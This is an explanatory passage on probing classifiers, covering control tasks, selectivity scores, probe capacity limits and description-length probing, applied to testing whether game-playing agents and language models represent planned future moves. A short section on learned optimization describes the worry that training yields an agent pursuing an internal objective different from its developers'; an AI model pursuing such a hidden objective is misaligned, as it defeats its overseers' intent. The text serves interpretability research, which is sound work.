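# Control tasks and probe selectivity when testing for representations of planned future moves

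## Probes, agents and future moves

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the internal activity of a larger neural network, which stays unchanged during the training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the early work, most of which looked for linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, in language models. Researchers have since used probes on agents, which are networks that choose actions in a game or simulated environment, to try to predict moves the agent has not yet made.

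A probe's success at predicting future moves may be evidence that the network plans ahead, but a probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to planning. Language researchers faced a similar problem and built controls for it. The best known is the control task, in which the same probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. Future moves differ from parts of speech in several ways, so these controls may not carry over.

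### Activations and linear probes

For example, an agent might move one square at a time on a four-by-four grid, with columns a to d from left to right and rows 1 to 4 from bottom to top. It starts on a1 and has to reach d4. Walls fill the four middle squares, which leaves two six-move routes: up the left side and along the top, or along the bottom and up the right side.

At each step, the agent's network receives a picture of the grid and computes lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The last layer turns these into a move. Suppose one layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the grid. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent with this layout in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

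The simplest probe is linear. Alain and Bengio gave such classifiers the name "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe has one weight vector w_k for each class k that it can answer with, and each weight vector is as long as the activation vector h. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the logit of the class:

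l_k = w_k · h

Many versions add a constant for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

If the logits for the classes UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER are 0.5, −1, −1, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 13, 3, 3, 59 and 22 per cent, so the probe predicts RIGHT. Five classes and 32 activations give 160 weights, the same number as in the smallest probes that Bush and colleagues used.

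Training adjusts the probe's weights to raise the probability of the correct class on a set of examples. Researchers then test the probe on examples that were not used in training. With agents, the training and test examples should come from different episodes (complete runs), because neighbouring steps of one episode show almost the same board. Bush and colleagues trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others, which were played on levels from a separate set.

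### Where the labels come from

A future-move label is an action the agent takes, or an effect it causes, at a later step than the one whose activations the probe reads. A linguist can annotate text for a part-of-speech probe, but researchers cannot label a future move until the agent has played it. They therefore run the agent, record its activations and what it does at every step, and then attach the later action to the earlier activations.

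In the grid, let the label of a square be the direction in which the agent next leaves it, or NEVER if the agent does not leave that square again before the episode ends. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a label of this form, together with a second one for the direction in which a box next moves off the square. If the grid agent takes the upper route, its labels at the first step look like this:

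| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT | NEVER (goal) |
| 3 | UP | NEVER (wall) | NEVER (wall) | NEVER |
| 2 | UP | NEVER (wall) | NEVER (wall) | NEVER |
| 1 | UP (start) | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |

If the agent took the lower route, the same board would have different labels, with RIGHT along the bottom and UP on the right. The labels therefore depend on the agent's behaviour, and if the agent makes a bad move, that move is still the correct label for the probe. The labels also change during the episode. Once the agent has stepped from a1 to a2, the label of a1 becomes NEVER.

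The label records what the agent eventually did, which may differ from what its activations indicated at the time. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which the probe first predicts one path for a box and later another, and the agent follows the later one. Scoring counts the early prediction as an error even if it accurately reflected a plan that the network then dropped. Partly for this reason, they excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming, from their probe data.

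Chess puzzles have known solutions, and in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) took the later move from them. They kept only puzzles that the network, Leela Chess Zero, solves, so the solution and the network's own play should agree.

### Macro F1

Ten of the sixteen labels in the table are NEVER, so a probe that always predicts NEVER, whatever the activations, gets 62.5 per cent of the squares right. Labels on real Sokoban boards are imbalanced in the same way, so Bush and colleagues report macro F1 instead of accuracy.

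The score starts from two quantities for each class. Precision P is the share of the probe's answers of that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases that the probe finds. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score of the class:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the per-class F1 scores, so a common class cannot dominate. The probe that always answers NEVER has a precision of 0.625 and a recall of 1 on that class, which gives an F1 of 0.77. Its F1 is zero for both UP and RIGHT, so its macro F1 over the three classes that occur on this board is 0.26.

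Published F1 scores are not always comparable. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found two formulas in use for macro F1. One averages the F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall first and then combines them, which can give a score up to 0.5 higher. They recommend the first. Macro F1 weights classes equally, but class frequency can still affect it because, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out, precision depends on how common a class is. Taufeeque and colleagues don't use macro F1. They compute F1 for one class against all the rest, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of Bush and colleagues.

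### What a high score can mean

Suppose a probe reads the grid agent's activations at the first step, before any move, and predicts the labels on held-out episodes with a macro F1 of 0.9. Belinkov stresses that such a score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. The result has at least three possible explanations.

The agent may represent a plan. In that case, its network has in some sense chosen the upper route while the agent is still on a1, and the activations for a4 and b4 encode that choice.

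A probe may also predict an agent's future moves because it has learned to compute them itself. Activations usually retain much of what the network sees, here the walls, the goal and the agent's position. A probe with enough capacity, meaning one that can learn a complex enough mapping, could take in the whole grid and work out a route from this information, or memorise routes from its training episodes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that the representation encodes. Some researchers take this into account when designing the probe. The plan decoder in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) outputs all the steps of a route at once, because a decoder that output them one by one could use its early answers to construct the later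 ones.

The remaining possibility is that the future move follows from visible structure. Once the grid agent has reached a2, the walls fix the rest of its path unless it turns back, so an observer can predict RIGHT at a4 without looking inside the network. A forced reply in chess is predictable in the same way, and an agent halfway down a corridor will most likely keep its current heading. If the grid agent always goes up first when both routes are open, an observer can predict its whole path from the map alone. A very small probe can score well in all these cases, so limiting its capacity does not remove the problem.

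A different tool helps assess each of these explanations. A control task estimates how much of the score could come from the probe's own learning. A current-state baseline is a probe trained on the raw observation, or simple features of it, instead of the activations. It shows how well the position alone predicts the move. An intervention changes the activations to test whether the agent's behavior depends on the information the probe decodes. More than one explanation can be true, with each accounting for part of the same score.

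### Plans, causally represented plans and search

The word "plan" needs pinning down before any of this can count for or against one. Taufeeque and colleagues offer three definitions.

They deliberately define a plan minimally, as a sequence of future actions. Any agent that keeps acting has a plan in this sense, even one that only reacts to each position, so the distinction between planning and reacting depends on the next definition.

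A causally represented plan meets two conditions. Let z_t be the state of the network now, s_k a hypothetical later state of the environment, a_k the action the agent takes there, and m a simple model such as logistic regression. The prediction condition is that m can extract the plan accurately enough that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), on average over later steps. In the grid, for example, m predicts from the current activations which way the agent will go if it stands on a4. The causality condition is that changing z_t changes the plan in the way m predicts, so a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) still holds after the change.

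A probe score alone is evidence only about the prediction condition, and the definition doesn't specify how accurate the probe must be to meet it. A score of 0.9 is weak evidence that the agent represents its future moves if predicting them from the map alone gives 0.88.

For the causality condition researchers need an intervention. Taufeeque and colleagues take the probe's weight vector p for the direction they want and find the smallest change to the activations h that lifts its logit to a chosen level α:

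h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h)

They also set the logits of the competing directions to zero. In the grid, if the probe reads UP at a1, the experimenter edits the activations there until the probe reads RIGHT, lets the network continue, and checks whether the agent sets off along the bottom. The level α needs some tuning, because the edit has no effect if α is too low and the agent starts to move at random if it is too high. Another method, activation patching, copies in activations from a run on a different input.

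In a well-known success, Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of Othello moves alone, without rules or a board, and decoded the state of the board from its activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when they edited the decoded board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Their probes were nonlinear, so from the decoding alone, the probes might have computed the board themselves, but the effect of the edits is much harder to explain that way.

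A probe can decode information that has little effect on a model's output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had language models complete rhyming couplets and trained linear probes on the activations at the line break, before the second line begins. In the largest model of each of the three families they tested, the probes could decode the coming rhyme. They then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched the output to the new rhyme in 63 per cent of samples at the best layer (with a wide interval, 48 to 78 per cent). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, and the models kept relying on the last word of the first line. There is a similar gap in the Sokoban work, where the probe for the agent's own direction reached an F1 of 72.3 per cent, but edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1 per cent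 of cases on average.

However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The network may store the same information elsewhere, or the edit may have changed one square and left contradictory information on its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect the latter problem in their own experiments.

*ParaScopes* (2025), a study of what language models encode about text they have yet to write, does not require both conditions. It counts information about later content as planning if a probe can decode it beforehand, though it acknowledges that a complex enough probe might infer plans that are not there. All three models in the rhyming experiment plan by this definition, whereas the evidence supports planning only in Gemma under the stricter definition used by Taufeeque and colleagues. The stricter definition seems more useful for agents, because the claim of interest is usually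 that they use look-ahead, meaning computation that represents later moves or their consequences and uses them to choose the current move.

Search is the last and strictest of the three definitions. A searching system generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network that holds a single causally represented plan and never compares it with another would not meet this definition. Bush and colleagues use an intermediate definition of planning, in which the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their Sokoban network does not search. A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes the same network as building paths forward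 from the boxes and backward from the targets, with stronger path segments suppressing conflicting ones, and calls this bidirectional search. Whether this suppression counts as evaluating outcomes depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

### Learned optimization

Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from the worry that training may produce an optimizer whose objective differs from the one its developers trained it on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to the doors,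 or it might navigate just as competently to the red objects.

On this account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so observing its behaviour cannot settle the question. This is a reason to examine activations, and Taufeeque and colleagues and Jenner and colleagues both cite the argument, but their results address only part of it. Decoding an agent's route to a red door does not show whether the agent is seeking doors or red things. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, leaving open whether it compares different lines.

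## How a control task and a selectivity score work

A part-of-speech probe reads the activations for one word in a sentence and predicts its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Many English words nearly always belong to the same class, so a probe that can recognise the word from its activations could get most answers right by memorising one tag per word, even if the network does nothing with parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise by giving it a second task, with the same inputs and possible answers, that it can solve only by memorising.

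Hewitt's 2019 blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, likens a probe that learns the task itself to a network that classifies a camera's pictures. The network's success doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images.

### Building the control task

Linguists call a word in the abstract a type and each occurrence of it in a text a token. For each type v in the vocabulary, the researcher draws a control behaviour C(v) at random. In part-of-speech tagging, C(v) is simply one of the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-made grammatical annotations. The researcher then goes through the text and labels every token with the tag drawn for its type, so that a sentence of T words gets the labels

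f_control(x_1, …, x_T) = C(x_1), …, C(x_T)

A fresh probe of the same kind then trains on the same activations with these labels, and the researcher tests it on held-out text. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang draw each tag about as often as it occurs in the corpus, but they say the exact distribution isn't crucial.

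A corpus of three short sentences, two for training and one for testing, is enough to do this by hand. The tags are DET (determiner), NOUN and VERB. Suppose the random draw assigns NOUN to *the*, VERB to *dogs*, DET to *run*, NOUN to *ends* and VERB to *cats*.

| Use | Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | the dogs run | DET, NOUN, VERB | NOUN, VERB, DET |
| Training | the run ends | DET, NOUN, VERB | NOUN, DET, NOUN |
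| Test | the cats run | DET, NOUN, VERB | NOUN, VERB, DET |

In the real task, *run* is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, so the probe needs activations that reflect the context. In the control task, *run* is labelled DET both times, so the probe only has to identify the word and output the label it learned for it.

A control task must have what Hewitt and Liang call structure and randomness. Structure means that every occurrence of a word type gets the same label, so what the probe learns about *run* in one sentence holds in the next. Randomness means that the researcher draws each type's label independently at random. The network cannot have learned these labels during training, because they have nothing to do with language, and the label of *dogs* doesn't help the probe predict the label of *cats*.

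A control behaviour can also be a rule. In Hewitt and Liang's other task, dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. Because the answer is a position in the sentence and sentences differ in length, the control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules rather than a fixed position: its tokens always attach to themselves, to the first word, or to the last word.

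Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the structure requirement. In English, *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The control task therefore lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult, and they argue that it may be fairly trivial and unlike natural language. A control task estimates how well a probe can memorise, so low accuracy on it does not show that the probe cannot work out ambiguous cases from context.

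### The ceiling

No probe can know the control label of a word that never occurred in its training data. If s is the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, the best accuracy a probe can expect is

ceiling = s + (1 − s) · c

In the toy corpus, two of the three test words occurred in training. A guess at the label of the third, *cats*, has a one in three chance of being right, so the ceiling on accuracy averages 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3, or about 78 per cent, over many draws of the labels.

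Pimentel and colleagues point out that a lookup table reaches this ceiling without any learned parameters. It returns the label each word had in training, or the most common label if the word is unseen. Its accuracy is one minus the product of the share of unseen tokens and the error rate of always guessing the most common label, which is the ceiling formula rearranged.

The ceiling on control accuracy can distort the selectivity score. Suppose only 60 per cent of the test tokens have a type that occurred in training, and guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The ceiling is then 64 per cent. A probe with 97 per cent accuracy on the real task would have a selectivity of at least 33 points even if it had memorised every training label. To account for this, researchers can report the ceiling next to the score, or compute control accuracy only on types that occurred in training.

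Differences in the control ceiling may affect comparisons between languages. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task of the original kind for part-of-speech tagging and applied it to seven language models. In each model's best layer, selectivity was between 31 and 43 points for isiXhosa, but between −0.8 and 7.6 for Igbo. They attribute the low Igbo scores to the small amount of text from related languages in the models' training data. However, isiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so its test set probably contains more words missing from the probe's training set. This would lower the control ceiling and raise selectivity, whatever the models represent.

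### Scores on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. ELMo has two contextual layers, and most of the experiments use the first. With default settings (1,000 units in each hidden layer, no regularization and nearly 40,000 training sentences), the part-of-speech probes scored as follows, in per cent:

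| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. On the control task, the probe with one hidden layer scores more than 20 points higher than the linear one, so it can memorise arbitrary tags for almost the whole vocabulary. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task may therefore come from its flexibility, as Hewitt and Liang suggest. The linear probe also memorises a good deal, scoring 71.2 per cent on the control task's arbitrary labels.

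The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The one with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled singular proper names ending in -s, such as *Systems* in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that it had picked up one sign of plurality and another of being a proper name, and combined them itself. If so, its distinction between singular and plural names partly reflects the probe. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same errors. They argue that a probe that makes fewer mistakes overall is less likely to misrepresent what the activations contain. The example is too small to settle the disagreement, and Hewitt and Liang offer it only as a possible illustration.

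Selectivity can be negative. In dependency edge prediction, the probe with one hidden layer got 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The control was slightly easier because the probe had only three attachment rules to memorise, whereas the real task requires some knowledge of syntax. A selectivity of zero therefore doesn't mean that the activations hold no information about the property, and scores from different tasks are not on a common scale.

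### Why the layers change places

Several earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. The natural conclusion is that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with an untrained contextualizer, a recurrent network with random weights that runs on ELMo's context-free word vectors. The linear probe gave these results (the control scores follow by subtraction):

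| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextualizer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer has higher selectivity than the first, although its accuracy on the real task is 0.6 points lower. Its 5.4-point advantage in selectivity comes entirely from its accuracy on the control task, which is 6.0 points lower.

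Hewitt and Liang explain that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. Word identity is a strong clue to the part of speech, especially in combination with other clues, and it is all a probe needs for the control task. The first layer's small lead on the real task could therefore come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of part of speech. A probe on the second layer has less access to word identity but does almost as well, which suggests that it relies more on information the network has worked out from context.

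The comparison with the untrained contextualizer fits this account. The probe with one hidden layer scores 97.1 per cent on the untrained activations and 97.0 on ELMo's second layer, so the second layer seems to add nothing if accuracy is the only measure. Selectivity, however, is 1.6 on the untrained activations and 8.8 on the second layer. The untrained network preserves word identity almost intact, and the probe can tag most words from their identity. Pimentel and colleagues interpret this case differently. The linear probe finds a small advantage for the second layer, which they take to show only that the information is more accessible there.

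The control task shows that the probe could exploit word identity more easily on the first layer, but not that it did so when it learned the real tags. Hewitt writes in his blog post that the result is consistent with the word-identity explanation but does not confirm it, and that it "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better. Confirming the explanation would take another experiment, such as removing word identity from the activations and retraining the probes.

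### Ratios instead of differences

Subtraction doesn't suit every task. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from language models' activations for their names. Their errors are distances in kilometres, and a difference of 1,000 kilometres between two errors is hard to interpret without knowing how large the errors are. They therefore use a ratio:

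probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

The score is 1 if the probe makes no errors on the real task, 0 if it does equally well on the real and control tasks, and negative if it does worse on the real task. Scores for city coordinates ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 across models and probes. One linear probe for country populations scored −0.24.

The ratio can also be applied to classification error rates, where it sometimes supports a different conclusion than subtraction does. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on the first layer has an error rate of 2.8 per cent on the real task and 28.8 per cent on the control task, which gives an error reduction of 0.90. On the second layer the error rates are 3.4 and 34.8 per cent, and the reduction is again 0.90. The two layers are tied on this measure, although their selectivity differs by 5.4 points. With the hidden-layer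 probe, the second layer still scores higher, at 0.75 against 0.63. The reversal under the linear probe thus depends partly on the choice of formula, which is a reason to publish both raw scores along with any summary computed from them.

### Shuffled labels

Liétard and colleagues also built their control tasks differently, by randomly permuting the target values across the dataset. They trained the probe on the shuffled data and averaged over ten repetitions. Shuffling example by example keeps the randomness of the original method but loses its structure.

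In the toy corpus, shuffling the training tags might make *the* a VERB in the first sentence and a NOUN in the second. Neither tag would help a probe predict the tag of *the* in the test sentence, which comes from the same shuffle. A high-capacity probe could memorise every training example and would still have to guess on the test set, so its control accuracy would be close to chance, like a tiny probe's.

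One of Liétard and colleagues' tasks was to predict whether two countries share a border. Accuracy on the real task was between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on the language model. On the shuffled control it was between 49 and 52 per cent, which they note is what random guessing between two answers would produce. The resulting selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 therefore measure how far the probe is above chance. They don't measure how much it can memorise, because a probe with ten times as many parameters should get the same control score.

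Hewitt and Liang mention earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who gave individual examples random labels to measure how much noise a neural network can fit. Random labels work for that purpose because fit is measured on the training set. Selectivity uses accuracy on held-out examples, so the control task's labels need some regularity that carries over to them.

The looser description is now common. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting control-task baselines and defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without mentioning types. A researcher could follow this definition and build either version. To interpret a selectivity score, the reader first needs to know whether the labels were fixed per type. Control accuracy near chance suggests that they were not, although a type-level control will also score near chance if the probe is very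 weak or almost no test types occurred in training.

The repetitions are worth copying in either case. In a type-level task, a single draw determines the label of every *the* in the corpus, so the labels drawn for a few frequent words can change the class frequencies and therefore the score.

### The objection from prompting

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where control tasks and another test disagree. They wanted to probe without a separate classifier, since a classifier could learn the task by itself. Their prompting probe gives the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question and takes the most probable of a set of label symbols as the answer. They freeze GPT-2's weights and train only a prefix, 200 artificial tokens placed before the input, to steer the model towards the task.

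They compared it with two ordinary probes, first on the trained GPT-2 and then on a copy with randomly reset weights. The accuracies on part-of-speech tagging and its control task were, in per cent:

| Probe | Trained: real | Trained: control | Selectivity | Reset: real | Reset: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| With a hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
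| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the reset network, prompting scored 13.14 per cent on the real task, barely above the 12.58 per cent from always giving the most common tag. The prefix had therefore learned almost nothing, while both ordinary probes had learned a fair amount. By this test, prompting depends most on what the network has learned. But it also has the highest control accuracy on the trained network, and so the lowest selectivity of the three methods.

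Li and colleagues resolve the conflict by arguing that accuracy on random labels depends on the network's representations as well as on the probe, whereas control tasks assume it is due to the probe alone. If that assumption were true, they reason, control accuracy should not depend on the network. But it fell for all three methods on the reset network, from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent for prompting.

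They don't say which property of the representations is responsible, but based on Hewitt and Liang's account of the layers, it is probably how easily a probe can tell words apart. To solve a control task, a probe must identify the word from the activations and then produce that word's label, which it can only learn from its training data. This also explains why control accuracy can be either higher or lower on an "untrained" model. Hewitt and Liang's untrained contextualizer runs on ELMo's own word vectors, from which a probe can easily tell words apart, and control accuracy was higher there than on the trained layers. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters, and control accuracy dropped.

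The objection is convincing against the claim that only the probe contributes to the control score, but less convincing as a defence of prompting. The prefix steers the network's own computation, so its failure on a network with random weights is little evidence of what it can do with a trained one. With the trained GPT-2, it learned arbitrary tags for words well enough to label about three quarters of the test tokens correctly, so it can memorise a considerable amount. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix may learn part of the task, and they leave open why it does so badly with random weights and so well with trained ones.

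The linear probe used activations from only GPT-2's last layer, whereas the probe with a hidden layer used a learned mixture of activations from all twelve layers. The 16-point gap between their selectivities therefore reflects the difference in activations as well as in probes.

### What the score can still be used for

The safest use of selectivity is to compare probes that read the same activations and perform about equally on the real task. Hewitt and Liang compared such probes in their first table. Because the activations are identical, the difference of more than 20 points in control accuracy must come from the probes, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. They also used selectivity to choose the size and regularization of their probes.

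Comparisons between layers or networks are weaker because both the ease of recognising types and the property of interest vary between them. In these comparisons, the score is useful mainly as a check on accuracy. If two layers differ by half a point on the real task and by six points on the control task, the half-point difference is not good evidence about which layer represents the property better.

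The control score measures how much a probe can memorise when there is nothing else to learn. Real tags follow regularities, and a probe may learn those instead of memorising. Selectivity is therefore not the network's share of the accuracy. If a linear probe scores 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, the 26-point difference can't simply be attributed to the network and the rest to the probe.

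Pimentel and colleagues also question why memorisation should count against a probe, since knowing words is a large part of knowing a language. This is a reasonable point for part-of-speech tagging, but it has less force for an agent's future moves, because a probe that has memorised the usual direction for each square of a board has not found a plan. Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing the control task with a control function, which reduces the activations to something simpler, such as the bare word, and measuring how much information about the property is lost. Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz that found the control-task and control-function criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

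A control task also needs types that recur, and many properties have no such types. Aduah and Meyer used their control task only for part-of-speech tagging. They compared the models with randomly initialised networks for the other two tasks, because no single word's identity could fix a random label for a news article's topic, and names of people and places often span several words. Belinkov raises the same concern about properties of whole sentences.

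Even with a well-built control task, high selectivity can come from patterns visible in the raw input, because random labels destroy those patterns along with every other regularity in the data. For example, English words ending in -ly are often adverbs, so a probe that had learned only this kind of spelling rule would do much better on real tags than on random ones. Its selectivity would be high even though the network had only passed on the letters. *Excess Separability* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting, detecting benchmark questions that a language model has already seen in training. The probe there separates two sets of questions, which may also differ in wording or style. The paper therefore requires two controls, a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences between the sets.

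## Limiting what the probe can learn by itself

If a probe does well on a control task, the obvious remedy is to weaken it until it can no longer memorise the control labels but still predicts the real ones. Hewitt and Liang tried this with their ELMo probes, tightening one limit at a time and measuring both accuracy on the real task and selectivity (real-task accuracy minus control-task accuracy).

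### What each limit restricts

A linear probe weighs each activation separately, so it can't learn a rule such as "RIGHT if exactly one of these two activations is high". A probe with a hidden layer can learn this rule because its hidden units respond to combinations of activations.

Some labels concern a pair of vectors. In dependency edge prediction, the probe scores every word j in the sentence as a possible parent of word i, and a bilinear probe computes this score as

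score(i, j) = h_jᵀ A h_i

The matrix A has one weight for every pairing of an activation from one word with an activation from the other. The probe can match features across the two words but can't combine features within a single word.

Rank limits how many independent features of the activations a linear or bilinear probe can use. To cap a linear probe's rank at ℓ, Hewitt and Liang split its weight matrix into a product, A = LR. R reduces the activations to ℓ numbers, and L computes the logits from those. With ℓ = 10, the probe can use only ten numbers about each word, which may be enough to tell nouns from verbs but leaves little room for thousands of arbitrary labels. Limiting the number of units in a hidden layer has a similar effect.

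Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that penalties and rank limits work differently. A rank limit removes functions the probe could otherwise represent, while a penalty leaves them all available but makes training less likely to arrive at those that need large weights.

Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero at each training step, so the probe can't depend on any single one. All activations are present during testing. Early stopping ends training after a fixed number of steps, which limits how far the weights can move from their starting values.

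Researchers can also train the probe on fewer examples. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from nearly 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. However, a smaller training set also contains fewer word types, which lowers the maximum possible control accuracy and accounts for part of any rise in selectivity.

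### Which limits raised selectivity

The table gives Hewitt and Liang's scores in per cent for the default settings, for dropout of 0.4, and for the setting they picked using the control task.

| Task and probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
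| Part of speech, one hidden layer | Default (1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | Dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | Default (1,000 units) | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | Dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
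| | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

(The paper's running text disagrees with its own table in two places. It attaches the bilinear probe's 16.7 to the default setting, and one sentence gives 45 hidden units instead of 10.)

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the part-of-speech probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task, so nearly all of its default capacity was unnecessary for tagging. Hewitt and Liang chose these settings by hand using the same development data on which they report results. This probably inflates the selectivity scores a little, though not by as much as 12 points.

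Dropout was the most popular regularizer for probes at the time, but it did not make the part-of-speech probe with a hidden layer more selective, probably because word identity is spread over many activations and the probe can still recognise a word when some are missing. Dropout did raise the bilinear probe's selectivity by ten points. This was more than weight decay did, though Hewitt and Liang preferred weight decay for its slightly higher accuracy. Early stopping had little effect on tagging but helped the dependency probes with hidden layers. Training on fewer sentences helped with tagging but greatly reduced accuracy on the real dependency edge task. The limits that worked did so only within a narrow range of settings, so a researcher can't assume that a regularizer has made a probe selective without measuring its selectivity.

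Linear probes were the most selective for part of speech in every row, and newer models show a similar pattern. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for the base form of a word (*walk* for *walked*) and for its inflection, such as past tense. On average, linear probes were more selective than probes with 64 hidden units on both tasks. The larger probe was more accurate on base forms, and Li and Subramani attribute part of its extra accuracy to memorisation. This is hard to establish because a word's spelling nearly always determines its base form, so the real task, like the control task, consists largely of learning one label per word. Selectivity for base forms was close to zero with either probe. The inflection result is better evidence, though the difference between the probes varied widely between models.

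### Measuring effort in bits

Researchers can measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels well, instead of choosing a single probe capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats this as a communication problem. A sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is close to zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct label, and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

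The receiver has no trained probe at the start, so in the online version of the method the two sides train one as they go. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the data run out. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples, the total code length is

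L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} Σ_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ p_i(y_n | h_n)

For example, a dataset might have 80 labels with four possible directions, so encoding each label with an uninformed guess takes 2 bits. The bit counts below, for a real task and a control task, are invented.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Real: bits per label | Real: total | Control: bits per label | Control: total |
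|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nothing | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 labels | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 labels | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 30 |
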